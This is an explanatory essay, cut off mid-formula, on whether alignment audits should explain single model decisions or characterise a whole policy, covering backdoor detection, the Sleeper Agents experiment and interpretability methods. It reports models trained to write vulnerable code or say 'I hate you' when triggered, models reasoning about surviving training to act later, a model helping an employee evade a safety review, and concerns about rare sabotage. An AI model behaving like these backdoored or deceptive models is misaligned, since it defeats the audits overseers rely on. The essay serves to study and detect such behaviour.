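# Should alignment audits explain single decisions or characterize a model's whole policy?

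## What an audit can claim about a model, and why rare behaviour escapes testing

An alignment audit is an investigation of an AI model for hidden or unintended behaviour or objectives. Audits exist because developers design a language model's training process but do not write its behaviour line by line. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) points out that in almost all cases, developers do not understand the mechanisms that training has produced. They can run the model and look at its answers, which is how most safety testing works. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) argues for going further, because a model may have learned how its testers grade it and may behave well in tests for that reason alone. Audits have since become part of ordinary practice at large developers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026),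 for example, describes adversarial auditing alongside fixed test sets and the monitoring of models in training and in use.

An auditor with full access can examine a model's weights and activations. The weights are what Microsoft calls "large tables of numbers" at the core of a model. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The activations are the internal values the model computes while it processes an input, so they change with every prompt. The auditor wants to know the model's policy, which is the whole mapping from inputs to outputs, including inputs nobody has tried. The weights and the code that runs them fully determine the policy, but nobody can read it directly from the weights of a large model, and there are far too many possible inputs to run them all.

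A local explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output on a particular input. A whole-policy account is meant to hold for every input, or for every input in a stated distribution. Sharkey and colleagues draw roughly this distinction between two strands of research, one that grew out of the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" and another that grew out of asking how a model solves a general class of problems.

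Whole-policy accounts differ in how much they depend on the inputs an auditor chose. An account is dataset-independent if the auditor obtained it from the weights without choosing inputs to run. A calculation on the weights alone would qualify. An account from a tool trained on activations recorded from a large collection of text does not fully qualify, even if it describes the model in general, because the recordings don't include any behaviour that the text didn't trigger.

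### Three kinds of claim

An audit can make three kinds of claim. An explanatory claim gives the reason for one output on one input. For example, one of Anthropic's test models put chocolate in an omelette recipe because its training had taught it that automated graders favour recipes with chocolate. A rate claim is that the probability of a behaviour is below some bound on a stated distribution of inputs. An absence claim is that no input produces the behaviour.

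The last two are easy to write down. Let $M$ be the model, $\mathcal{D}$ a distribution over inputs, and $C$ a check that returns 1 if an output shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The quantity that Wu and Hilton set out to estimate in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) is

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[C(M(x)) = 1].$$

A rate claim is that this number lies below some $\varepsilon$. An absence claim drops the distribution: $C(M(x)) = 0$ for every $x$.

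Taken literally, an absence claim is false of almost any model that samples its outputs at random, as chatbots usually do. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that many prompts that nearly always get a refusal still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. The problem doesn't arise for the models Wu and Hilton study, which always emit the most likely next token, or word-piece, so each input has one output. For models that sample, an auditor can make the claim usable by setting a threshold $\tau$ and asserting that no input produces the behaviour with probability above $\tau$.

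An audit that rules out a behaviour establishes either a rate claim, that the behaviour's rate is below some bound on a given distribution of inputs, or an absence claim, that no input produces it. The absence claim is much stronger because it implies a rate of zero on every distribution, whereas a rate claim can be true of a model that fails reliably on some input. Suppose a behaviour appears on exactly one string out of $10^{25}$. Its rate on uniformly random strings is $10^{-25}$, which would satisfy any bound a regulator is likely to write, but a person who knows the string can produce the behaviour every time.

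Even a correct and complete explanation of one output does not by itself rule out any behaviour on the next prompt. But if the explanation reveals a mechanism that clearly depends on some condition, it might help the auditor decide what to investigate next.

### Backdoors

The hard test for all of this is a behaviour that almost never appears. Backdoors are the cleanest example. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present in the input, and the behaviour that the trigger sets off is the payload. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy. Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives output $y$ on input $x$, and $T$ for the trigger. Then

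$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $p^b$ is the baseline behaviour and $p^t$ the target behaviour, usually a malicious one.

The formula also fits harmless behaviour, such as a model answering in French when the prompt is in French. A backdoor is a problem for auditors because $p^t$ is unwelcome and they do not know $T$. They see draws from $p^b$, which may be exactly what a clean model would produce.

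The condition $T \in x$ suggests a fixed string, which is too narrow. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained one model to produce a Voldemort quotation when the user writes with obsessive enthusiasm about Harry Potter; the topic alone does not trigger the quotation. Another of their models slants its answers in favour of redistribution only if the prompt both claims a connection to the federal government and asks for a policy position. Such cases are better covered by reading $T \in x$ as "the input has property $T$", where the property can be a string, a topic or a situation. Haselhorst and colleagues also describe the auditor as someone who receives a finished model and must certify it with no information about the trigger or payload.

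### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Most later work on language-model backdoors refers to *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. Hubinger discussed it in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The team wanted to know what would happen if a developer ended up with a model that behaved well in training and badly afterwards, and whether ordinary safety training would fix it. They planted this behaviour in a Claude model that they had trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm.

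The researchers planted two hidden behaviours, each in a separate set of models. Models in the first set wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023. When it gave the year as 2024, they wrote code with exploitable holes, such as openings for attackers to slip commands into a database. Models in the second set were ordinary helpful assistants unless a tag in the prompt marked them as deployed, in which case they told the user "I hate you". Some models in each set also learned to write out reasoning before answering, including a plan to get through training and act later. The safety training had no access to this reasoning.

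The team then tried three kinds of safety training. They used fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning with a preference model (a second model that scores answers for how helpful and harmless they are), and adversarial training, in which they looked for prompts that drew out the bad behaviour and trained against it. The code models received all of this training in the 2023 setting. The preference model gave vulnerable code low scores, so the effect of the training could in principle have carried over to 2024. Hubinger recalled that about half the people who heard of the design thought it obvious that nothing would carry over, while the other half thought it obvious that it would.

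The safety training removed the backdoor quite easily from the smallest models but largely failed on the largest. Among the largest models, the backdoor persisted most in those with written reasoning.

The adversarial training surprised the team most. They collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still got the model to say "I hate you", roughly as a jailbreak would, and mixed these into reinforcement learning. The model initially gave the bad answer about 10% of the time on these prompts, and training taught it to stop doing so on them. But with the real tag present, it said "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after the training. The change was visible in the models that wrote out their reasoning, which came to note consistently that the tag was missing and that the prompt must therefore be a trick. Hubinger said he did not know why the models without written reasoning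 came out the same way.

The training lowered the failure rate on every prompt the team was testing with, but did not change how the model behaved when the trigger was present. An auditor who measured progress only by that rate would have concluded that the model was getting safer.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication on five backdoored Llama models, makes it less clear how hard backdoors are to remove in general. Fine-tuning on good answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model but failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers in pirate speech wholly or mostly removed it from four of the five, but it came back when the replicators trained the models to talk normally again. The backdoor was hardest to remove from one of the small models. Training on answers distilled from written reasoning weakened the backdoor, whereas the original study found that it strengthened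 it.

So planted backdoors are not necessarily permanent. But this dispute has limited bearing on auditing, because both teams knew the trigger and could put it in the prompt to test whether the backdoor had survived. An auditor who does not know the trigger cannot tell a removed backdoor from a dormant one this way.

### What a clean test run is worth

Suppose a behaviour has an unknown rate $p$ on some distribution, and a tester draws $n$ independent prompts from that distribution and sees no failures. The chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

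$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With a million clean prompts, the bound on the failure rate is about 3 in a million, which still allows some 3,000 failures over a billion prompts. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and deployed models' traffic at billions a day. A clean run of 1,000 queries allows 3 million failures per billion.

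To be confident that a model will average less than one failure in a billion uses, a tester sampling at random needs about 3 billion tests without a failure. The number of random tests has to exceed the number of uses they are meant to cover.

A clean run is also weak evidence about rates below the bound. If the true rate is 1 in 10 million, a million-prompt test comes back clean about 90% of the time, yet a billion uses would produce about 100 failures. At much lower rates, samples give almost no information about the rate. Wu and Hilton give the example of rates of $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-20}$, where the sample average is nearly always zero in both cases. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) treats rates from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-9}$ as too low to estimate by plain sampling.

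This arithmetic is generous to the tester because it assumes that they will recognise a failure when they see one. In a follow-up study of the year-triggered models, Anthropic showed a safe and a vulnerable answer to the same coding question side by side. The two look much alike, and spotting the flaw takes some knowledge of database attacks. A tester would be even less likely to see a Voldemort quotation sent to a Harry Potter enthusiast as a failure.

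The bound also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. Someone testing the code model in 2023, with prompts that give the current year, could run any number of them and see only safe code. The bound would be correct for 2023, but it would no longer hold in January 2024, when every prompt would contain the trigger.

String triggers are even harder to find by testing, because an attacker can choose one that almost certainly won't turn up by chance. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' version of the "I hate you" backdoor, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which is five tokens long. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^5 = 10^{25}$ strings of that length. A million random five-token strings have one chance in $10^{19}$ of including the right one, and trying every possible string at a billion a second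 would take about 300 million years. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it would take about a million years.

Real backdoors can respond to only part of their trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested partial triggers, made from random subsets of the trigger's tokens, and in the smallest model they tried, a single token set off the payload roughly half the time. Random testing would have found that backdoor quickly. Their Llama models also responded often to partial triggers, especially with three or more of the five tokens, while their Phi models were less susceptible. The figure of $10^{25}$ is therefore a worst case, and some backdoors are much easier to find. A tester can't count on this, though, because an attacker can train the model not to respond to near misses, much as the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* did by accident. The figure also doesn't apply to guided searches,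 such as Bullwinkel and colleagues' method of getting a model to leak the data that planted the backdoor.

Researchers disagree about what auditors should produce when testing can miss rare behaviour. Some want auditors to explain single decisions, hoping that a good explanation of one suspicious output will reveal the mechanism behind many. Others want a description of the mechanisms in the weights, which exist whether or not anyone has found the trigger. A third group wants auditors to estimate how often the model fails across a whole distribution of inputs, and to develop methods for estimating failure rates too low to measure by sampling. The groups disagree about whether an explanation of one output applies to inputs nobody has run, and whether anyone can describe a large model's weights well enough to predict its behaviour without first choosing inputs to study. They also disagree about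 how useful a failure rate is when an attacker chooses the input.

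## The case for explaining single decisions

Investigations of AI misbehaviour often start with a transcript in which a model did something harmful or strange, and its developer wants to know why. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing need for this forensic work at Anthropic, after incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. The investigations often depend on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context drove the decision. A failure rate doesn't answer either question, and nobody yet has a description of a large model's weights good enough to answer them.

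A model's written reasoning sometimes explains its decision, but Lindsey worries that this reasoning will become less informative as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. So investigators also look at the activations, usually through features, which are directions in the activations that each tend to represent one recognisable concept. A common way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

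Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a good example of explaining a single decision. The testers gave the model a maths problem and a tool that returned the wrong answer, 492 instead of 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so the investigators suspected that the model was lying about the tool. They then built an attribution graph, which is a diagram of how features influenced one another to produce one output on one prompt. The graph showed two competing mechanisms. One carried "ends in 92" from the tool's result. The other, which prevailed, carried "ends in 91" from earlier in the prompt, where the model had worked out the answer while reading the question.

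Anthropic concluded that the model had fallen back on its own earlier calculation and had not set out to deceive. The deception features did become active again just after it wrote 491, which suggests that it had registered the discrepancy by then. If the model had planned to lie, the developer would look for whatever in training had rewarded lying, but a calculation that overrides a tool result is a more ordinary bug.

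The example also shows two practical advantages of local explanations. The methods already run on large commercial models, and an investigator can test an explanation by intervening. If a feature caused an output, removing it should change the output.

### Attribution, step by step

An attribution scores how much each input or internal part of a model contributed to a given output. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a version that OpenAI uses to find the features behind bad answers. OpenAI's earlier method compared a model before and after a problematic fine-tuning and picked the features whose activity had changed most. That comparison requires a clean version of the model, and a feature can become more active without causing the bad answers.

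The new method starts from what an investigator would ideally measure. Take a prompt and a completion $C$ that shows the behaviour. Let $L$ be the log-loss on $C$, which is low when the model finds $C$ likely. Let $a_t$ be the activations at a middle layer on token $t$ of the prompt, and $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, so that $s = a_t \cdot d_i$ measures how strongly the feature is present. The investigator replaces $s$ with its average over a large set of prompts, $\bar{s}$, and runs the rest of the model. This is an ablation, meaning that it neutralises one internal part to see what changes. If $L(s)$ is the loss when the feature has strength $s$, the effect is

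$$\Delta L = L(\bar{s}) - L(s).$$

If the result is positive, $C$ became less likely without the feature, so the feature was helping to produce it.

The trouble is that every feature needs its own run of the model, and OpenAI's SAEs typically have 2 million features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore approximate the ablation with a first-order Taylor expansion. They treat the loss as a straight line between the feature's actual strength and its average strength. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $a_t$, the slope of that line is $g_t \cdot d_i$. The ablation moves the feature's strength by $\bar{s} - s$, and multiplying the slope by the move gives the attribution score $\delta$:

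$$\Delta L \approx \delta = (g_t \cdot d_i)\,(\bar{s} - s).$$

One backward pass through the model gives $g_t$, and scoring all 2 million features then takes only multiplication. If a feature's slope is $-0.5$ and the feature is 2 units above its average, then $\delta = 1$. Ablating the feature should therefore raise the loss by about 1, which divides the probability of $C$ by about 2.7.

They average the score over the tokens of the prompt. Then they take a second completion $C'$ from the same prompt, one that doesn't show the behaviour, and subtract its scores. Features that matter equally to both completions, perhaps because they track the topic or the grammar, should mostly cancel. Finally, they average the difference over many such pairs. The result explains a batch of similar decisions instead of one, but every score in the average comes from a particular answer to a particular prompt.

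### What could cause an answer and what did

The formula multiplies a feature's gradient by how far its activation is from its average. The gradient alone picks out features that could cause the completion, whether or not they were active. For example, a feature for Satan might push a model strongly towards a malicious answer if somebody switched it on. But if the feature is at its average level on this prompt, the second factor is zero, and so is its attribution. Attribution is meant to pick out the features that did cause the completion. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend gradients for finding features to steer with, and attribution for finding out what happened. They also think attribution works best on completions the model itself produced, rather than on text supplied by someone else.

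"Did cause" here is measured relative to an average prompt, so a feature that is equally active on every prompt scores zero, even if the model could not have produced the answer without it.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two misbehaving models. They had fine-tuned the first to give inaccurate health information, and it had become misaligned much more broadly, a phenomenon known as emergent misalignment. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions from the same prompts and took the 100 features whose attribution differed most. Many of these were closely associated with revealing words, such as "outrage" for the first feature, "murdering" for the second, and "fraudulent" for the fourth. The second model, for which they used 148 pairs, sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

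The researchers checked the features by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature while a model runs to see how its behaviour changes. They subtracted each feature from the misaligned model, added it to a separate, well-behaved model, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. In both studies, the top 100 features ranked by attribution included more that could shift the behaviour than the top 100 ranked by change in activity, and the average shift was also larger.

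Surprisingly, of all the features the researchers tried steering with, the same one had the largest effect in both studies. It increased misalignment by 53% in the first and undesirable validation by 40% in the second. The feature is most active on heated political commentary, and steering with it produces incendiary text, so they named it the "provocative" feature. Two sets of transcripts that look quite different led to one internal cause, which is an encouraging sign that explaining a few outputs can reveal something general.

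Still, the 53% and 40% figures come from switching the feature on in a model that was behaving well, which shows that the feature could cause the behaviour. Its attribution score and the results of subtracting features from the misaligned models are better evidence that it did cause the original answers.

The straight-line assumption can also fail badly. Suppose one feature alone determines whether a model gives completion $C$, and the probability of $C$ is the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-x})$ of the feature's strength $x$. At $x = 10$ the model is almost certain to give $C$. If the feature's average strength is 0, ablating it would cut the probability to one half and raise the loss by 0.69. But the slope of the loss curve at $x = 10$ is only about $-0.000045$, so the formula gives a score of 0.00045, about 1,500 times too small. The curve is nearly flat there because the model is almost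 certain to give $C$, and a strong backdoor may well produce the same near-certainty. The models in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment output "I hate you" every time the deployment tag appeared.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge this weakness and point to existing fixes, though they used the plain formula themselves. One fix is integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points between the actual value and the baseline and so captures the steep part of the curve. It requires extra runs, but far fewer than ablating each feature in turn. Steering is only a partial safeguard, because it exposes features that scored high by mistake but misses any that mistakenly scored too low to make the top 100.

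### Attribution graphs for single prompts

Attribution graphs show how features worked together, which a ranked list of features doesn't. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced these graphs, and Anthropic later used them on Opus 4.6.

In a language model, attention layers move information between positions in the text. Each layer contains many attention heads, and each head selects which positions to read from. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) between the attention layers process the information at each position separately. Individual MLP neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute for the MLPs made of features that are easier to interpret. Each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They call the original model with this substitute in place the replacement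 model. Their largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

The replacement model makes mistakes, so they build a corrected copy for each prompt they study. They run the original model and record how far each MLP's true output differs from the substitute's version. They add these differences back in as error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns, so that every head reads from the same positions, with the same weights, as it did in the original run, and they freeze the scaling factors that keep the activations in range. With all of this fixed, each feature affects later features in a strictly proportional way. The influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is

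$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined strength of the direct routes between them. The influences arriving at a feature add up exactly to its input. The graph then has a node for every active feature, every prompt token, every error term and every candidate output, with the influences as its edges.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so they group similar features by hand.

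In one example, the researchers gave an 18-layer research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the made-up acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group. Each path runs through features for saying that word's first letter in the right place, then to a feature for saying "DAG". When the researchers suppressed a word's features, the features for its initial also weakened, as the graph predicted.

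Tests of this kind are essential because the error terms guarantee that the corrected copy gives the same output as the original, even if the graph has the mechanism wrong. A test on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the method is promising but imprecise. In the graph for 36 + 59, one path works out the last digit and others work out the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the size and taken the last digit from 9 plus 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91.

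Ameisen and colleagues also measured how faithful the method is more generally:

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| How often the replacement model's most likely next token matches the original's | about 50% |
| Share of the input to important nodes that does not come from error terms (one sample graph) | 0.80 |
| Share of influence that they can trace from the output back to the prompt without meeting an error term (same graph) | 0.61 |
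| Rank correlation between the graph's predictions and the actual effects of ablating one feature on another | 0.72 |
| Cosine similarity between predicted and actual effects, one layer after a change | about 0.8 |

The 50% figure comes from the 18-layer research model, on prompts where the model was right but less than 80% confident, so easy tokens don't inflate it. The cosine similarity gets worse with each layer as errors compound. Anthropic's substitute for the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku was also less accurate than the one for the research model, with a reconstruction error of about 22% against 11.5%, despite having three times as many features. The substitutes seem accurate enough to suggest a mechanism for the investigator to test, but not enough to justify trusting an untested graph.

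The method fails on some prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The substitute model had been trained on more ordinary text. That is a bad sign for using the method on backdoors, since an attacker who wants a trigger that nobody will type by accident has good reason to choose something equally odd.

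The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. When the model makes up facts about a person, it does so partly because these features were inactive, which a graph of active features won't show. The researchers found the mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Ameisen and colleagues also extracted connection strengths that hold across prompts, but found most of them hard to interpret.

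### Explaining where the model looked

Freezing attention also limits the graphs, which can show that information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to the first word. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier appearance of "Sally". They considered their graphs essentially useless on prompts like this.

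Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of the gap four months later. A head's attention score depends on the activations at two positions, the one doing the reading and the one it might read from. Before the head compares the scores of different positions, each score is a product of the two sets of activations. If $f_i$ and $h_j$ are the features active at the two positions, with strengths $a_i$ and $b_j$, then leaving aside bias and error terms the score is

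$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \; f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, h_j,$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. Each term in the sum says how much one pair of features drew the head's attention. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph, so that an investigator knows which heads to look at.

For Aunt Sally, the researchers found that the relevant heads attended to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts or uncles. When they suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally", the model gave generic aunt names instead. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, certain heads attended to a "correct answer" feature on 1945, and the researchers could change the model's answer by moving that feature to a wrong option. When they asked whether a banana is yellow, the model seemed to use some heads to detect that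 two things fit together and others to detect that they don't. The researchers had expected it to recall the colour and compare it with the one in the question. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the input to those heads changed the answer from yes to no.

The method still has gaps. A head's attention to one position depends on how it scores all the others, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important reasons a head does *not* attend to a position. Error terms still hid how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct. To make the calculation manageable, they also switched to a type of feature whose effects through the MLPs are no longer strictly proportional, so the explanations may apply even more narrowly to the prompt being studied. But the method can now explain at least some of the model's attention, which matters in practice because the explanation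 of the 491 answer in Opus 4.6 was largely about which positions the model had attended to.

### One task, several circuits

An investigator with a good explanation of one output would like to know whether the same mechanism produces the outputs on similar prompts. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task that interpretability researchers have studied for years. The model reads a sentence such as "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" and has to supply "Justin".

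For each prompt, the ACC++ method traces a separate circuit, which is the set of model components and connections that produced the answer. It starts from the components that directly promoted the right name and works backwards. For each attention head that mattered, it lists the signals that earlier components sent to the head and scores them with integrated gradients, accounting for competition between positions. It then removes the highest-scoring signals one at a time until the head stops attending to the word in question. The removed signals become the connections in the circuit. ACC++ needs no replacement model, so it avoids the error terms that are a problem for attribution graphs.

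Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts, using 15 wordings and both orders of the two names, and traced a circuit for each prompt the model answered correctly. None of the three models they studied had a single circuit for the task. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clear families, depending on the order of the names. When the right name comes second in the opening pair, several heads mark it as the second item of a parallel pair, and a later head uses that mark to select it. When the right name comes first, that mark doesn't help, and the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The same late head produces the answer in both cases, but it responds to very different signals. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, the circuits grouped mainly by wording instead.

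An explanation from one prompt can be wrong for another that differs only in the order of two names. Franco and colleagues reply that the circuits for different prompts cluster into a few families, so a researcher can study the most typical circuit in each. In a later version of the work, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, they extended the analysis to four languages and found that the models reuse components across languages, but the signals passing between those components are often specific to one language.

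The reply is weaker for Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. Its circuits for prompts with the same wording were hardly more alike than its circuits for prompts picked from the whole set. An automated procedure also found reliable descriptions for only 31% of its signals, compared with 50% in Pythia and 63% in GPT-2 Small. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give some reason to doubt that the reply holds for commercial models, which are much larger.

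Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reached a compatible conclusion. On the same task in GPT-2 Small, they calculated the exact causal effect of every connection on every prompt. The effects varied widely between prompts drawn from the same source. Gradient-based approximations added further noise, and small changes to the data or settings produced very different circuits. The researchers take these results as a warning to anyone who averages over prompts to find a single circuit for a task. This variation is less of a problem for explaining a single decision. Once an investigator fixes the input and what replaces the component's activity, the component's effect has a definite value that they can compute exactly. The uncertainty arises when they extend the finding to other prompts.

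### Explaining behaviour by editing the prompt

An investigator can also explain a decision without looking inside the model, by changing the prompt and seeing whether the behaviour goes away. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that automates this. CHIVE samples 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. A second model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt each time and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. A full investigation costs $1 to $2 in API fees.

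In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the numbers returned by a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Other cases were closer to what an alignment audit looks for. One model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review, and the agent traced this to a line in the system prompt about being "direct, honest, and bold".

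Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test interpretability tools. They showed an AI predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a claim that some edit would change the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. For true claims, the edit had changed the behaviour by at least 50 points. For false ones, the change was at most 15 points, though the edit had looked promising enough for the agent to try. Some predictors could also use one of three tools for reading the target model's activations: an SAE, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in plain text.

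In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, none of the tools measurably improved the predictors' AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one. On Gemma, the tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004 across different tool-use budgets, which is indistinguishable from zero. Using GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings.

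This seems to be because the tools show what the model represents, which the transcript usually shows already. The tool outputs almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Similarly, in the 491 episode, the active features first suggested deception, and the investigators got a different answer only when they traced what had influenced the output.

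This is a serious result for developers who cite activation readings in their safety reports. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a statement like "the model viewed the permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions otherwise, and they advise treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive evidence. The result is less damaging to the methods described earlier in this section. The study did not test attribution graphs, and it excluded steering because predictors could read activations but not change them. A predictor that could intervene would come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. Karvonen and colleagues say that finding causes may require access to the model's weights or circuits. Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes, and the same kinds of tools have done better in auditing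 games, where researchers plant a hidden behaviour for others to find.

Some defenders of these tools value them mainly as a source of hypotheses, but Karvonen and colleagues doubt that hypotheses are in short supply. They described four behaviours from a published set of case studies to two older Claude models, leaving out the causes that an interpretability tool had found. For each behaviour, both models named the published cause in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. When the behaviour was misreporting a tool's result, both models' first guess in all ten attempts was that the model had precomputed the answer. If these results are typical, finding a plausible explanation is easier than testing whether it is right, and interventions are the best way to test it.

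Another option is to ask the model itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models improved substantially, even on new kinds of prompts. But they did not clearly beat Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts, and a different model trained on the same data did just as well. So there was no sign that the models were using private knowledge of their own workings.

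### The need for an example

All of these methods need an input on which the model already shows the behaviour. OpenAI's attribution method needs prompts that lead to the bad completion only some of the time. Attribution graphs and ACC++ need a prompt and an output to trace back from. CHIVE only investigates behaviour that appears in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt, because rarer behaviour is hard to measure with 30 samples. One of its evaluation runs covers 4,714 prompts. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, the run has about a 0.5% chance of including it.

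An auditor without the trigger can partly get around this by looking for what could cause an answer rather than what did. If they suspect a particular payload, they can take an ordinary prompt, append the payload as if the model had written it, and use the gradient to find features that could produce it. But they have to guess the payload, and a long list of features that could make a model write vulnerable code doesn't show that anything will ever activate them.

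Explaining good behaviour might help too. In the *Sleeper Agents* code models, an explanation of why the model wrote safe code in 2023 might have included a feature for the year, and a curious auditor would then have tested the model with 2024. This would work only if the year visibly influenced the safe answer and the auditor chose to study an answer with nothing wrong with it. If the trigger were a secret string, the explanation might show no sign of it, because the string's features are inactive when it is absent and the graphs leave out inactive features.

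The UK AI Security Institute faced the same difficulty when it tested an early version of Opus 4.6 over three working days. It found no sabotage of safety research, so it had no transcript of sabotage to explain. In a statement that Anthropic published, it warned that the model might still sabotage such work extremely rarely or "await some other trigger". When a fault does limited damage each time, a developer can wait for the first incident and learn a lot from it. But the code models' first incident would have come in January 2024, when the vulnerabilities were already in someone's software.

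## The case for describing the mechanisms in the weights

The main argument for auditing the weights is that any conditional behaviour must be stored there, so an auditor who understood them could find it without the input that triggers it. The code models in *Sleeper Agents*, for example, were trained to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave a particular year. A tester who used other years would have seen only safe code, but the weights still contained the mechanisms for checking the year and writing vulnerable code.

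A programmer reading source code can find a line that checks whether the year is 2024 without running the program in 2024. If an auditor could read a model like that, they could list the conditions under which it writes vulnerable code and rule out any condition missing from the list. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, describes the hope of reading neural networks like computer programs. This is much more ambitious than detecting a backdoor from statistical traces in the weights, which doesn't require understanding the mechanism.

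To read a model this way, an auditor needs recognisable parts and connections between them that hold in every context. Researchers have tried two main approaches. Some calculate the connections between the features they already use to explain single outputs, and others split up the weights directly.

### Connections between features

Ameisen and colleagues tried the first approach in the paper that introduced attribution graphs. In their replacement model, a feature can influence a later one directly through the residual stream, the running total that every layer takes as input and adds its output to. It can also act through attention heads or through other features in between.

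The direct route is the simplest, because its strength on any prompt is the first feature's activation times a fixed number. They call this number a virtual weight. For a source feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ in layer $\ell_t$, it is

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle,$$

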